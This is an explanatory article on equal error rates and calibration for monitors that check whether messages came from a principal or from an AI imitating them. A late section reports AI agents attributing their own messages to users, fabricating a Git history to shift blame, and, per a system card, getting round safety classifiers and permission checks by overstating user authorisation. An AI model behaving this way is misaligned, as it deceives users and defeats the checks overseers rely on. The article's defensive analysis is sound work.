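# The Equal Error Rate and the Detection of AI Impersonation

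## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

The equal error rate (EER) measures how accurately a verification system works. Such a system takes an input and a claim about who produced it, then accepts or rejects the claim. It can err by accepting an impostor or by rejecting the real person. Adjusting a setting called the threshold makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. A lower EER is better, and a system whose output is unrelated to identity has an EER of 50%. Engineers quote the EER for fingerprint readers, for face recognition and very often for systems that recognise people by voice.

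The EER calculation also works outside biometrics. For example, a company might want to check whether an instruction bearing its director's name came from the director or from an AI system imitating the director's prose. It could run a monitor, a program that scores how well each message fits its supposed sender (the principal) and uses the score to accept or reject the message. Anyone who tests the monitor on a set of real and imitated messages can calculate its EER and report it in the same form as a fingerprint reader's. It is less clear whether the monitor's EER means as much, because an AI agent can change how it imitates the principal, whereas a fingertip stays the same.

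### How a monitor reaches a decision

Verification starts with enrolment, in which the system collects samples known to come from the principal, reduces them to measurable features and stores the result as a reference. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, distinguish a template, which holds the features of one ideal sample, from a model, which covers the likely range of the person's samples. Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics*, point out that speech researchers prefer to talk of models because a voice varies so much between recordings. Writing varies at least as much, so a model would also suit a message monitor better.

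When a new input arrives, the system compares it with the reference and produces a similarity score. In speaker verification, the score is often the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much more probable the recording is if the right person is speaking than if somebody else is. Other scales are possible. Martin, Doddington and colleagues, in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*, let the systems in their evaluations use any scale, provided that larger values meant a likelier match and that the scale stayed the same across decisions. A score of 1.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other inputs. The monitor accepts inputs that score at or above a threshold and rejects the rest.

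To learn how often those decisions go wrong, a tester runs trials with known answers. In a genuine trial the input really does come from the principal. In an impostor trial it comes from someone or something else. With t for the threshold, the false acceptance rate (FAR) and the false rejection rate (FRR) are:

- FAR(t) = the share of impostor trials that score t or higher
- FRR(t) = the share of genuine trials that score below t

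The two rates have separate denominators, so adding ten thousand genuine messages does not change the FAR. Neither rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of impersonations in real traffic.

Raising the threshold switches every trial that scored between the old setting and the new one from accepted to rejected. Rejecting the impostor trials in that band lowers the FAR, and rejecting the genuine ones raises the FRR. Neither rate can move the other way. A monitor that rejects everything has an FAR of zero and an FRR of 100%. The only way to lower both rates together is to get better scores, which overlap less between genuine and impostor trials.

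### A worked example

Suppose impostor scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and genuine scores follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. Let Φ(x) be the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the system accepts scores of t or more, it falsely accepts an impostor score with probability 1 − Φ(t), which equals Φ(−t), and falsely rejects a genuine score with probability Φ(t − 3).

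| Threshold | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 50.0% |

The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the means, where each is Φ(−1.5), so the EER is about 6.7%. The EER describes only that threshold, and a cautious operator would probably choose another. Letting in only 1% of impostors requires raising the threshold to about 2.33, where the monitor rejects a quarter of the principal's own messages.

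The 3 in the example is arbitrary. Whenever the two spreads are equal, the rates meet at the midpoint, so if d is the distance between the means in standard deviations, then

EER = Φ(−d/2).

A separation of 1 gives an EER of 31%, a separation of 2 gives 16%, 4 gives 2.3% and 5 gives 0.6%. Conversely, an EER of 1% implies a separation of about 4.65. Under these assumptions, the EER determines d, and d determines the whole table, but real scores rarely fit the assumptions this well.

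### Finding the EER in real data

A real test yields a finite number of scores, so the two rates move in steps. In a toy test with eight impostor trials and five genuine ones, the FAR can only be a multiple of 12.5% and the FRR a multiple of 20%, so they can be equal only at 0% or 100%. Suppose the impostors score −1.1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.2, and the genuine messages score 1.1, 1.9, 2.8, 3.2 and 4.0. With the threshold at 1.2, two of the eight impostors get through (25%) and one of the five genuine messages fails (20%). At 1.5, the FAR falls to 12.5% and the FRR stays at 20%.

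*Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common rule in full, which is to average the two error rates at the threshold where the gap between them is smallest. Here that threshold is 1.2, and the EER is 22.5%.

The tester finds the EER threshold after the test, from labelled trials, so it depends on the test data as much as on the system. When Kwok and colleagues swapped one subset of their speech data for another, the threshold moved from −3.78 to 1.95. A monitor in use has no labels, so it has to run at a threshold that someone set beforehand.

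Thirteen trials are far too few. Mansfield and Wayman repeat a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. At an error rate of 6.7%, that means about 450 trials of each kind. They add that the rule is optimistic because it assumes independent trials, and ten samples from each of a hundred people give less information than one from each of a thousand.

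Scores exactly at the threshold also need a convention. The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), counts them as matches in its main account of the error trade-off but as non-matches in its sample code. The choice would make no noticeable difference with finely graded scores. If a monitor gives whole marks out of ten, however, it could substantially change both error rates at a stated threshold, although the set of achievable pairs of error rates stays the same.

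### The ROC and DET curves

Plotting those pairs gives a curve. The older version, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), has the FAR on the horizontal axis and the share of genuine trials accepted, 1 − FRR, on the vertical. Each threshold contributes one point; in the worked example, the threshold 1.5 gives the point at 6.7% on the horizontal axis and 93.3% on the vertical. A perfect system's curve would reach the top left corner, and the curve of one no better than chance would follow the diagonal. The curves of good systems all pass close to the top left corner, so they are hard to tell apart by eye.

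Martin and colleagues introduced the detection error trade-off (DET) curve in 1997. It plots FAR against FRR on normal deviate axes, which place a rate p at Φ⁻¹(p), the number of standard deviations from the mean that cuts off a lower tail of that size. A rate of 50% goes at 0, 15.9% at −1, 2.3% at −2 and 0.13% at −3, so small error rates get as much room as large ones.

On these axes the worked example becomes a straight line, because the horizontal position, −t, and the vertical position, t − 3, add up to −3 at every threshold. A better system with the same equal spreads gives a parallel line closer to the lower left. The EER is the point where the line crosses the diagonal of equal rates. If the genuine and impostor scores have different spreads, the line's slope changes, and two systems can have the same EER but differ at every other point on their lines.

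A straight DET curve shows that some rescaling of the scores would make both distributions normal. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when the score scale is squashed or stretched, and it can be straight even if the scores themselves aren't normally distributed. Martin and colleagues found that real DET curves from speaker and language recognition were roughly straight over much of their range, and they took a straight line as visual confirmation that the scores were normally distributed. This slightly overstates what a straight line shows, but the weaker conclusion is enough for most purposes.

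### Where the measures came from

John Swets, the psychologist most closely linked with the ideas behind these curves, borrowed the approach from radar experts of the Second World War and adapted it to human decisions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. Signal detection theory itself developed in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. There, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal detectors and Spike Tanner applied it to perception. Swets and David Green extended it into a general account of how people detect faint sounds and other stimuli. A listener trying to hear a tone in noise also has a threshold and can trade misses against false alarms.

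Speaker recognition researchers adopted the same tools. From the mid-1990s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran evaluations in which research groups tested their systems on common data under common rules. In *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues (2000) used DET curves to show how performance changed with the length of the recording, the speaker's sex and the type of telephone handset. Testers of fingerprint readers and other biometric devices also adopted the curves. They needed a common practice. Mansfield and Wayman, looking back over two decades of device testing, found "conflicting and contradictory testing protocols", sometimes from a single organisation.

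A single number was also attractive because it made systems easier to compare. In the worked example, the same monitor has an FAR of 16% at a threshold of 1 and 2% at a threshold of 2. If two laboratories each chose their own threshold, the FARs they reported would mostly reflect those choices. A curve avoids this problem, but curves can't be sorted into a ranking. The EER doesn't depend on a threshold chosen by the tester, and it gives a single figure that can be ranked.

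Specialists were never quite comfortable with the EER. Martin and colleagues wrote in the DET paper that a single performance number is "inadequate" where two errors trade off, and ISO/IEC now lists the EER among summary statistics that are "deprecated". Bonastre and colleagues accept this criticism but defend the EER as a compact summary of how well a classifier discriminates between the two kinds of input. That description is fair, but the EER doesn't show whether anyone has chosen a sensible threshold, given the consequences of each kind of error.

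### False matches, false acceptances and false positives

Biometric testers also distinguish the false match rate from the FAR. The false match rate applies to a single comparison of one sample with one reference, while the FAR applies to a whole transaction, which may allow several attempts. If a system gives everyone three tries, an impostor needs only one match to be accepted. In the worked example at threshold 1.5, three independent tries would raise the impostor's chance from 6.7% to 18.7%, and the principal's chance of failing all three would drop to about 0.03%. Real attempts by one person are not independent, so ISO/IEC requires testers to measure transaction rates directly instead of calculating them this way.

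When a system allows a single attempt, the FAR as ISO/IEC defines it equals the false match rate multiplied by the share of samples successfully captured. *How are biometric systems evaluated?*, a trade-press guide from Biometric Update, treats the two rates as equal in this case, which is nearly right but leaves out samples that the system fails to capture. For a message monitor, the equivalent of a failed capture would be a message too short to score. If the monitor rejects such messages, its FAR goes down a little and its FRR goes up.

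The word "positive" causes worse confusion. In medicine, a positive is a case where the condition is present, such as cancer in Swets's (2000) example of a radiologist. In a verification system, the condition could be either the right speaker or a fake. Bonastre and colleagues look for the right speaker, so their false positive is an impostor who gets in, whereas Kwok and colleagues look for fakes, so theirs is genuine speech that the detector flags. The statistical terms "Type I" and "Type II" are also used inconsistently. Mansfield and Wayman test the hypothesis that the user's claim is true, so they call a false acceptance Type II, but the sample code in the 2021 standard labels it Type I.

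| Source | Impostor accepted | Genuine input rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mansfield and Wayman | false acceptance, Type II | false rejection, Type I |
| ISO/IEC | false acceptance, type I | false rejection, type II |
| Bonastre and colleagues | false alarm | miss |
| Kwok and colleagues | false negative | false positive |

"False alarm" has the same problem. In speaker recognition it means accepting the wrong person, but a security team whose monitor raises an alarm at suspected impersonations would naturally use it for the opposite error. This confusion doesn't affect the EER, because the two error rates are equal there and swapping their names changes nothing. But a reader has to find out which class the writer treated as positive before comparing a claim such as "95% detection at a 1% false positive rate" with other results.

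### Impostors who do not try

The FAR is only as informative as the impostor trials used to measure it, and in most biometric tests the impostors don't try to deceive. Mansfield and Wayman call these zero-effort attempts. A person submits their own biometric as if claiming their own identity, and the tester scores it against somebody else's reference. In a signature test, for example, the impostor signs their own name. By comparing everybody's samples with everybody else's references, a tester can get thousands of impostor trials without hiring a forger. For a message monitor, the equivalent is scoring a colleague's ordinary email against the director's reference. Mansfield and Wayman accept that easily imitated traits may call for a second measure with active impostors, but they don't cover the methods or skill of the imitation. ISO/IEC also excludes people who deliberately try to subvert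 the system.

Applying a measured FAR to daily use also assumes that the impostor distribution is stationary, meaning that impostor scores follow the same distribution in use as in the test. Even without deliberate imitation, laboratory figures are a poor guide to performance in use. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, in *Fundamental Issues in Biometric Performance Testing*, trace their work to a 1994 question from the Biometric Consortium about why performance in the field differs from performance in the laboratory, "often by orders of magnitude". Deliberate imitation can add to the difference by raising impostor scores. In the worked example, impostors whose scores averaged 1 instead of 0 would get past the threshold of 1.5 about 31% of the time. The FRR depends only on the principal's messages and would stay at 6.7%, so the principal would notice no difference.

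## Setting up the test for a monitor that checks who wrote a message

Before measuring an EER for the director's monitor, a tester has to decide what corresponds to each part of a biometric test. For most parts, this is easy.

| Biometric test | Message monitor |
|---|---|
| Identity claim | The sender's name, or an agent's statement that its user approved something |
| Enrolled sample | Messages known to be the director's own |
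| New sample | The incoming message, or several messages joined together |
| Score | Similarity to the enrolled messages, often as a likelihood ratio |
| Threshold | The score at which staff act on the message without checking further |
| Genuine trial | A message from the director that the tester kept out of the enrolment |
| Impostor trial | A message from another person or an AI system, tested under the director's name |

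*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) works through these steps with emails, text messages and tweets. A verifier receives some texts by a known author and a questioned text, and returns a score. Calibration then converts the score into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Positive values favour the claimed author and negative values favour somebody else, so zero is the natural threshold.

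In the tweet test, the questioned text is a bundle of tweets totaling 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That makes sense for an investigator who has a suspect's whole account, but a company that has to act on a two-line payment instruction needs an error rate measured on two-line messages.

Many tests also have no particular principal. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) contains 428,150 texts by 153,825 people, and each trial is a pair of texts by the same author or by different authors. The best of the 50 systems tested had an EER of 7.6%. The same threshold was used for all the authors, so this figure is a kind of average, and a particular director could be much easier or harder to recognise.

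The 7.6% EER also applies only to checking a claimed name. The test pool held 21,808 texts, so at the EER threshold the system would wrongly match a typical query to roughly 1,650 texts by other people. Huang and colleagues also used the same scores for the much harder task of searching the pool for an author's other texts, and one of those texts appeared in the top five results for only about a quarter of the queries.

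### The director, a machine, or a particular machine

Staff who receive an odd payment instruction might want to know whether the director wrote it, whether a machine wrote it, or which AI system wrote it. The question determines which messages count as impostors. A colleague's forgery is an impostor trial if they ask about the director, but it belongs with the genuine human writing if they ask about machines. If they want to recognise one AI system's output, the impostors include every other AI system's output.

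Consider two imaginary monitors. A style monitor scores how closely a message resembles the director's past messages, and a machine-text monitor scores how human the prose looks. Out of 100 messages from each source, they accept these numbers:

| Source of the message | Style monitor | Machine-text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The director | 95 | 95 |
| A colleague | 5 | 95 |
| AI system A, imitating the director | 60 | 5 |
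| AI system B, imitating the director | 60 | 5 |

The style monitor has an EER of 5% when tested against colleagues, but at the same threshold it accepts 60% of the AI imitations. The machine-text monitor also has an EER of 5%, but only against AI systems, and it accepts 95% of a colleague's forgeries because the colleague is human. Neither monitor separates system A from system B at these thresholds, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise either one as having a 5% EER.

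The company could require a message to pass both monitors. If the monitors' errors are independent, about 5% of colleagues' messages and 3% of AI imitations would get through, and the FRR would roughly double to 10%. This works well as long as the director never uses an AI system to write.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, answer all three questions using one collection of Amazon product reviews. With the verifier they chose, a random pair of reviews by one person looked more alike than a random pair by two people in about 96% of comparisons. They also trained classifiers to sort reviews into seven classes, one for humans and one for each of six AI models. The classifiers labeled about 87% of reviews correctly overall, and over 95% of human reviews. They labeled below 74% of Gemini 3 Pro's reviews correctly, and most often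 mistook the rest for human reviews. The classifiers also often confused GPT 5.2 with GPT 5.2 Pro.

The threshold that best separated human authors accepted 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations, so good performance on humans did not guarantee good performance on machines. A classifier that sorts reviews into seven classes would also have to put a review from an eighth source, such as next year's model, into one of those seven.

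A monitor meant to check who wrote a message can also end up detecting whether a machine wrote it. Zeng and Nini found that two neural verifiers rejected imitations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, more reliably than they rejected texts by other people. The imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the target authors' writing, and Zeng and Nini suggest that the verifiers may have been partly detecting machine text. If so, the verifiers would do worse against an AI system whose prose looked more human. They would presumably also reject messages that the director had asked an AI assistant to draft.

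### Length, subject and the amount of enrolled text

Even when all the impostors are human, the tester's choice of texts can change the EER by a factor of two. In AuthBench, the lowest EER any system reached was 10.4% on texts of up to 10 tokens, 7.8% on 11 to 100, 6.0% on 101 to 500 and 4.8% on longer texts.

An approval such as "Fine, go ahead" belongs in the shortest group, but 10.4% is probably too optimistic for it. Huang and colleagues count every text by another author as an impostor, and their pool covers ten languages, so many impostor trials apparently compare texts in different languages, such as Korean and Spanish. A forger would be harder to detect because they would at least write in the right language. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that length, language and genre overlap in their collection, so length may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

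Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, varied the questioned text and the known text separately. They measured performance with Cllr, a score that penalises likelihood ratios for favouring the wrong answer, most heavily when they favour it strongly. A perfect verifier scores zero, and an uninformative one scores 1.

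Barlow and colleagues got strong results on text messages from 46 people when they had at least 200 tokens each of known and questioned text. With only 100 tokens of known text, one of their three methods did no better than an uninformative verifier. They also tested office emails from 40 accounts, with up to about 9,500 tokens each of known and questioned text. There the cost fell below 0.005 in some conditions with at least 3,500 tokens of known text. These results are a reason to enrol as much of the director's writing as possible. A company can enrol years of the director's email, but this doesn't lengthen the approvals the monitor has to check.

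Length can distort the scores too. LambdaG, the verifier in this study, adds up evidence across a text, so a long or repetitive text can get an exaggerated score. Barlow and colleagues tested a correction for length and another for repetition. Without such corrections, a threshold that suits long emails may be wrong for short ones. This breaks the condition Martin and colleagues set for their evaluations, that the score scale must stay the same from one decision to the next.

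Differences in subject matter can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose the director's enrolled messages are all about acquisitions and the colleagues' test messages are about travel expenses. A monitor could tell them apart by vocabulary alone, and it would then accept almost any forgery about an acquisition. To prevent this, Barlow and colleagues replace content words, such as nouns and verbs, with their grammatical labels before scoring. They also strip greetings and signatures from the office emails. Leaving signatures in would lower the EER, because colleagues sign their own names, but it wouldn't help the monitor catch a forger who types the director's name.

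*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) uses fan fiction, reviews and forum posts from a German website. It controls for subject matter through its choice of pairs. For example, two reviews by the same author always concern different stories. The paper reports F1, which combines the share of accepted pairs that are genuine with the share of genuine pairs that are accepted. Its tests contain equal numbers of genuine and non-genuine pairs, so if both error rates are e, both shares are 1 − e, and so is F1. An F1 of 0.89 therefore corresponds to an EER of about 11%, provided the threshold is near the equal-error point.

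That 0.89 was the best result for pairs of reviews. The best was 0.78 for two forum posts and 0.77 for a review paired with a forum post. Pairs of a story and a text from another genre were harder. Reviews stayed easiest when Kiefer and colleagues cut or extended every text to 500 words, so differences in length don't explain the ranking of the genres. When they plotted authors by measurable features of style, the points grouped mainly by genre, even though the same people had written in several genres. A company that enrols the director's board reports and then monitors chat messages should expect the difference in genre to make authorship harder to check.

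Training data also mattered. A verifier trained on stories or forum posts scored about 0.2 lower in F1 on reviews than one trained on reviews. Training on a mixture of genres gave the best results on most tests. A tester can therefore get quite different EERs for the same director, even without an adversary, by changing the monitor's training data or the texts it compares.

### A principal whose style changes

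A writing sample may no longer be usable after ten years, unlike an enrolled fingerprint. Kiefer and colleagues compared texts written up to ten years apart. For reviews, F1 fell from 0.90 for texts less than a year apart to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart. For stories and forum posts, it fell by about 0.08. Much of the decline came soon after the first year.

F1 combines both kinds of error, so the result doesn't show how many genuine pairs the verifier rejected. Suppose both error rates were 10% at the start and the FAR stayed there, as it might if texts by different people didn't become more alike with age. An F1 of 0.69 would then imply an FRR of about 42%. The director would notice long before the security team did, because the monitor would keep blocking real messages.

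Re-enrolling the director every few months keeps the reference up to date, but it makes the monitor depend on recent messages, some of which may not be entirely the director's own writing. An impostor's message that gets past the monitor could also end up in the next enrolment.

### When an assistant drafts the messages

AI assistance can change a principal's apparent style much faster than age does. In the worked example, the director's messages score 3 on average and impostors' messages score 0. Suppose an assistant starts drafting a fifth of the director's messages, and those drafts score 1 on average. At the old threshold of 1.5, the FRR rises from 6.7% to about 19%. Moving the threshold to the new equal-error point gives an EER of about 13%, twice the original figure, even though the monitor and the impostors haven't changed.

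The impostor scores may also change, because if the director's colleagues use the same assistant, everybody's messages become more alike. Kiefer and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this, including a finding that AI assistance can raise false acceptances in authorship verification.

Kiefer and colleagues found no such effect in their own data. They divided their collection into four periods, trained on three and tested on the fourth. Texts from 2023 to 2025, after the release of ChatGPT, were not consistently harder than older ones. This is weak reassurance for an office, because nobody had labelled which texts AI had helped to write. They also point out that fan-fiction communities have reservations about AI-generated text, so the site may contain little of it. To know how its own EER has changed, a company would have to record which of the director's messages had AI help, and how much.

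Detecting more accurately who wrote a message does not solve the harder problem of determining whether it was authorised. Suppose the director tells an AI assistant to send a supplier the agreed delivery date. The assistant does so, then sends a second message accepting a higher price, which the director never discussed. Both messages come from the same AI system and mailbox and have the same style, but the director authorised only the first. A perfect test of whether the director typed the messages would reject both, and a perfect test of whether the assistant wrote them would accept both. If authorised and unauthorised messages have the same distribution of scores, the EER for telling them apart is 50%.

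Enrolling the assistant's drafts as genuine would reduce the false rejections, but it would also help any impostor who uses the same commercial model, since the monitor would treat that model's style as a sign of the director. Recognising the AI system is useful mainly for flagging messages that clearly came from a system the director never uses, because anyone with an account could have produced a message with the usual one.

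### What a fingerprint reader can take for granted

Kiefer and colleagues consider the phrase "linguistic fingerprint" misleading because style changes over time and depends on audience, topic and medium. The comparison also fails for forgery. A forger has to obtain a fingerprint and make a physical copy of it, but every email the director sends shows their style, so regular correspondents collect the same material that the company would use for enrolment.

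Having samples of someone's writing doesn't guarantee a good imitation. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists found that he used them for a different grammatical function. An AI system can try to imitate many people at once, with far less effort than Starbuck needed.

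A fingerprint reader captures the print directly, usually on hardware that its operator controls. A message monitor receives text that has already passed through a keyboard, a mail server and perhaps an AI agent's software. A fault or an intruder at any of these points could change the words or the name attached to them. The monitor is testing whether that name is correct, so it can't use the name as evidence.

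Some fingerprint readers also check that the finger belongs to a living person. Text has no comparable sign that its author was present. Zeng and Nini describe how the perpetrators in the murders of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl texted the victims' families from the victims' phones. An impostor could also resend one of the director's old approvals, which would match the director's style because the director wrote it. A cryptographic signature can tie a message to a particular key, but a person or program with access to the key could misuse it.

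### Agents that attributed approvals to their users

With AI agents, the name attached to a message can be wrong even if nobody meant to deceive. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a case of this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent wrote a message saying some typos were intentional, deployed the work anyway, and then attributed the message to Dwyer.

Dwyer also collected two reports from other users. In one, Claude generated the instruction "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an Nvidia AI chip) and attributed it to the user. In the other, Claude asked whether to commit its progress (save the changes to the project's record) and treated its own question as the user's approval.

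Dwyer suspects that the harness, the software around the model that labels each message with its source, marked the model's internal messages as the user's. But other people reported similar behaviour with different models and interfaces, so a fault in one company's harness is less likely to explain every case. The mistakes seem to happen when a conversation nears the limit of how much text the model can process.

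These cases involved no attempt to imitate the user. A style monitor might have caught them, since the words were Claude's own, but both messages in the other users' reports were only five words long, and authorship verification is weakest on very short texts.

Coding agents have also forged digital evidence, and *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of their failures, lists 53 cases. In one, an agent caused a crash and then made up a Git commit history (a log of who changed what in a project) that shifted the blame for its changes. Such a false history misattributes work, though not necessarily to the user.

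Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a related problem, which Anthropic found while monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with some in which the model started other agents with permission checks turned off, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that in all of them the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no separate goal of its own.

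Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its earlier model Claude Opus 5. So if one agent overstates an approval and passes it on, the receiving agent may not catch the error. A style monitor would be little help here, because an agent can overstate an approval in its own words without pretending that the user wrote them. The receiving agent would need to check the claim against a record of the user's instructions.

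## What the EER guarantees when the score distributions stay fixed

If genuine and impostor scores follow the same distributions in daily use as they did in the test, the EER limits the number of errors at other thresholds too. *Out of a hundred trials* (Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart, 2021) explains that a perfectly calibrated speaker verifier's error rate is never higher than its EER, whatever the mix of genuine and impostor trials, provided that the threshold suits the mix.

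### Why the EER is an upper limit

Let P be the share of trials that are genuine, so that 1 − P is the base rate of impersonation. At a threshold t, the overall error rate is

P × FRR(t) + (1 − P) × FAR(t).

A monitor that accepts everything is wrong only about the impostors, so its error rate is 1 − P. If it rejects everything, its error rate is P. At the EER threshold, it is equally error-prone on both kinds of trial, so the mix makes no difference and the overall error rate is the EER. The best threshold can do no worse than any of these, which gives the bound:

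error rate ≤ min(EER, P, 1 − P).

To apply the best threshold, the monitor needs a likelihood ratio for each message and should accept the message when the ratio is at least (1 − P)/P. For example, if 90% of messages are genuine, it should accept a message unless the score is more than nine times as probable for an impostor as for the principal.

In the earlier worked example, where impostor scores averaged 0 and genuine scores 3, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a score s is 3s − 4.5. A score of 1.5 favours neither side, and a score of 2.5 favours the principal by about 20 to 1. The best thresholds for four mixes are:

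| Share genuine (P) | Best threshold | FAR | FRR | Error rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 0.77 | 22.1% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| 99% | −0.03 | 51.3% | 0.12% | 0.63% | 1% |
| 99.9% | −0.80 | 78.9% | 0.007% | 0.086% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the monitor makes the fewest errors when it lets 79% of impostors through. Impostors are so rare there that the false rejections added by a stricter threshold would outnumber the false acceptances it prevented.

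Brümmer and colleagues also prove that the EER is the error rate at the worst possible P, when the threshold is the best one for that P. If P rises slightly, the error rate changes at the rate FRR − FAR. The small move in the best threshold has no effect, because it removes as many errors of one kind as it adds of the other. When genuine trials are rare, the best threshold is strict and the FRR exceeds the FAR, so the error rate rises with P until genuine trials are common enough that the threshold becomes lenient and the FAR exceeds the FRR. The error rate therefore peaks where the FRR and FAR are equal, which is the EER. *t-EER* (2023), which is mainly about a metric that adds spoofed inputs as a third class, interprets the EER as the total error rate under the "worst-possible" prior P.

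This makes the EER a sensible target for engineers. Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, point out that the best achievable error rate forms an arch when plotted against P, so lowering the top of the arch, which is the EER, tends to lower the rest. But the top can also shift to a different value of P, and then a new system with a lower EER can make more errors than the old one at some values of P.

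If the log-likelihood ratios are normally distributed as well as calibrated, the EER determines their whole distribution. Genuine and impostor trials then have the same standard deviation, σ, and means of σ²/2 and −σ²/2 respectively. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) shows that σ equals the separation d in the earlier formula, EER = Φ(−d/2). An EER of 6.7% gives a σ of 3 and a median likelihood ratio for genuine messages of about 90 to 1 in favour of the principal. An EER of 2.3% gives a σ of 4 and a median of about 3,000 to 1. A tester can check the assumption by comparing the standard deviations of the genuine and impostor trials. If they clearly differ, the ratios are either miscalibrated or not normal, and the EER no longer determines the rest of the curve.

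### When the likelihood ratios are wrong

*Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the proof and lists its requirements: perfect likelihood ratios, decisions made at the threshold (1 − P)/P, and equal costs for the two kinds of error. The EER depends only on the order of the scores, so it provides no evidence that the likelihood ratios are right.

Suppose the monitor in the worked example reported every log-likelihood ratio 4.5 too high. Its EER would still be 6.7%. But if half the messages were impersonations, it would accept half of those and make errors on 25% of all messages. If 90% were impersonations, it would make errors on 21%, while rejecting every message would be wrong only 10% of the time. Brümmer and de Villiers call a system badly calibrated at any mix where people would make better decisions without it.

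Brümmer and colleagues found such a failure when they tested one speaker verifier on three data sets. On two of them, the error rate was somewhat above the EER but below the lowest rate achievable without the verifier. On the third, which contained very clean speech, the verifier had an EER of about 0.1%, but the error rate far exceeded both limits. They attribute this to a shift in the data that left the calibration unsuitable for such clean recordings. A more complex verifier, trained on more varied speech, was much better calibrated on all three sets.

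Fixing the calibration takes labelled trials, which a tester also needs to calculate an EER. Brümmer and de Villiers offer two methods. One assumes only that higher scores favour the principal and finds the best possible mapping on the training data. The other is logistic regression, which fits a simple formula and usually does better on new data. Neither method can correct for calibrating on the wrong impostors. If a company calibrates its monitor on colleagues' emails, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times as probable for the director as for a colleague, but the ratio could be different for an AI system.

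Calibration can also make a monitor with a high EER useful. Suppose genuine scores average 0, half the impostors average −4 and the other half average 4, all with a standard deviation of 1. The high-scoring impostors might be AI imitations that overuse the director's favourite phrases. A single threshold at 0 misclassifies half of each class, so the EER is 50%. But the likelihood ratio is high only near 0, and a monitor that accepted only scores between −2 and 2 would have an FRR of 4.6% and an FAR of 2.3%.

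With a small test, whether the EER is the worst case also depends on how the tester calculates it. Brümmer and de Villiers recommend joining the best points of the ROC curve with straight lines and reading the EER where FAR equals FRR. A point on such a line corresponds to switching at random between two thresholds. For the toy test of thirteen trials described earlier, this method gives 15.4%, while averaging the two closest rates gives 22.5%. Only the 15.4% is the true worst case over P for those trials, and a tester can reach it only by choosing the best thresholds with the answers already known.

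### Rare impersonations and unequal costs

Impersonations are probably a tiny share of most people's mail. Suppose a company receives 100,000 messages in its director's name, 100 of them impersonations, and runs a monitor at the EER threshold, where both error rates are 2%.

| | Accepted | Rejected, raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 99,900 genuine messages | 97,902 | 1,998 |
| 100 impersonations | 2 | 98 |

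The monitor catches 98 of the 100 impersonations, but under 5% of its 2,096 alarms are correct. It makes 2,000 errors in total, a rate of 2%, whereas accepting everything would produce 100 errors, a rate of 0.1%.

This is consistent with the bound, which is 0.1% for this mix, because the EER threshold doesn't minimise errors when 99.9% of messages are genuine. If the scores are normal with equal spreads, the best threshold would produce about 45 errors. About 9 would be false alarms, and the rest would be missed impersonations, more than a third of all the impersonations.

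Few companies would want that, because paying a forged invoice costs far more than telephoning the director to check a real one. Let C_R be the cost of a false rejection and C_A the cost of a false acceptance. The expected cost per message is then

C_R × P × FRR + C_A × (1 − P) × FAR,

and the monitor should accept when the likelihood ratio is at least C_A(1 − P)/(C_R P).

Suppose a false alarm costs $10 and a missed impersonation costs $10,000. Accepting everything would cost $1 million. At the EER threshold, the two missed impersonations cost $20,000 and the false alarms cost $19,980, about $40,000 in total. The likelihood-ratio threshold that minimizes expected cost is almost exactly 1, because the 1,000-to-1 cost ratio nearly cancels the base rate of one in 1,000. With these costs, the EER threshold is about the best one. Using the monitor at the EER threshold is cheaper than accepting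 everything as long as a missed impersonation costs more than about 20 times as much as a false alarm.

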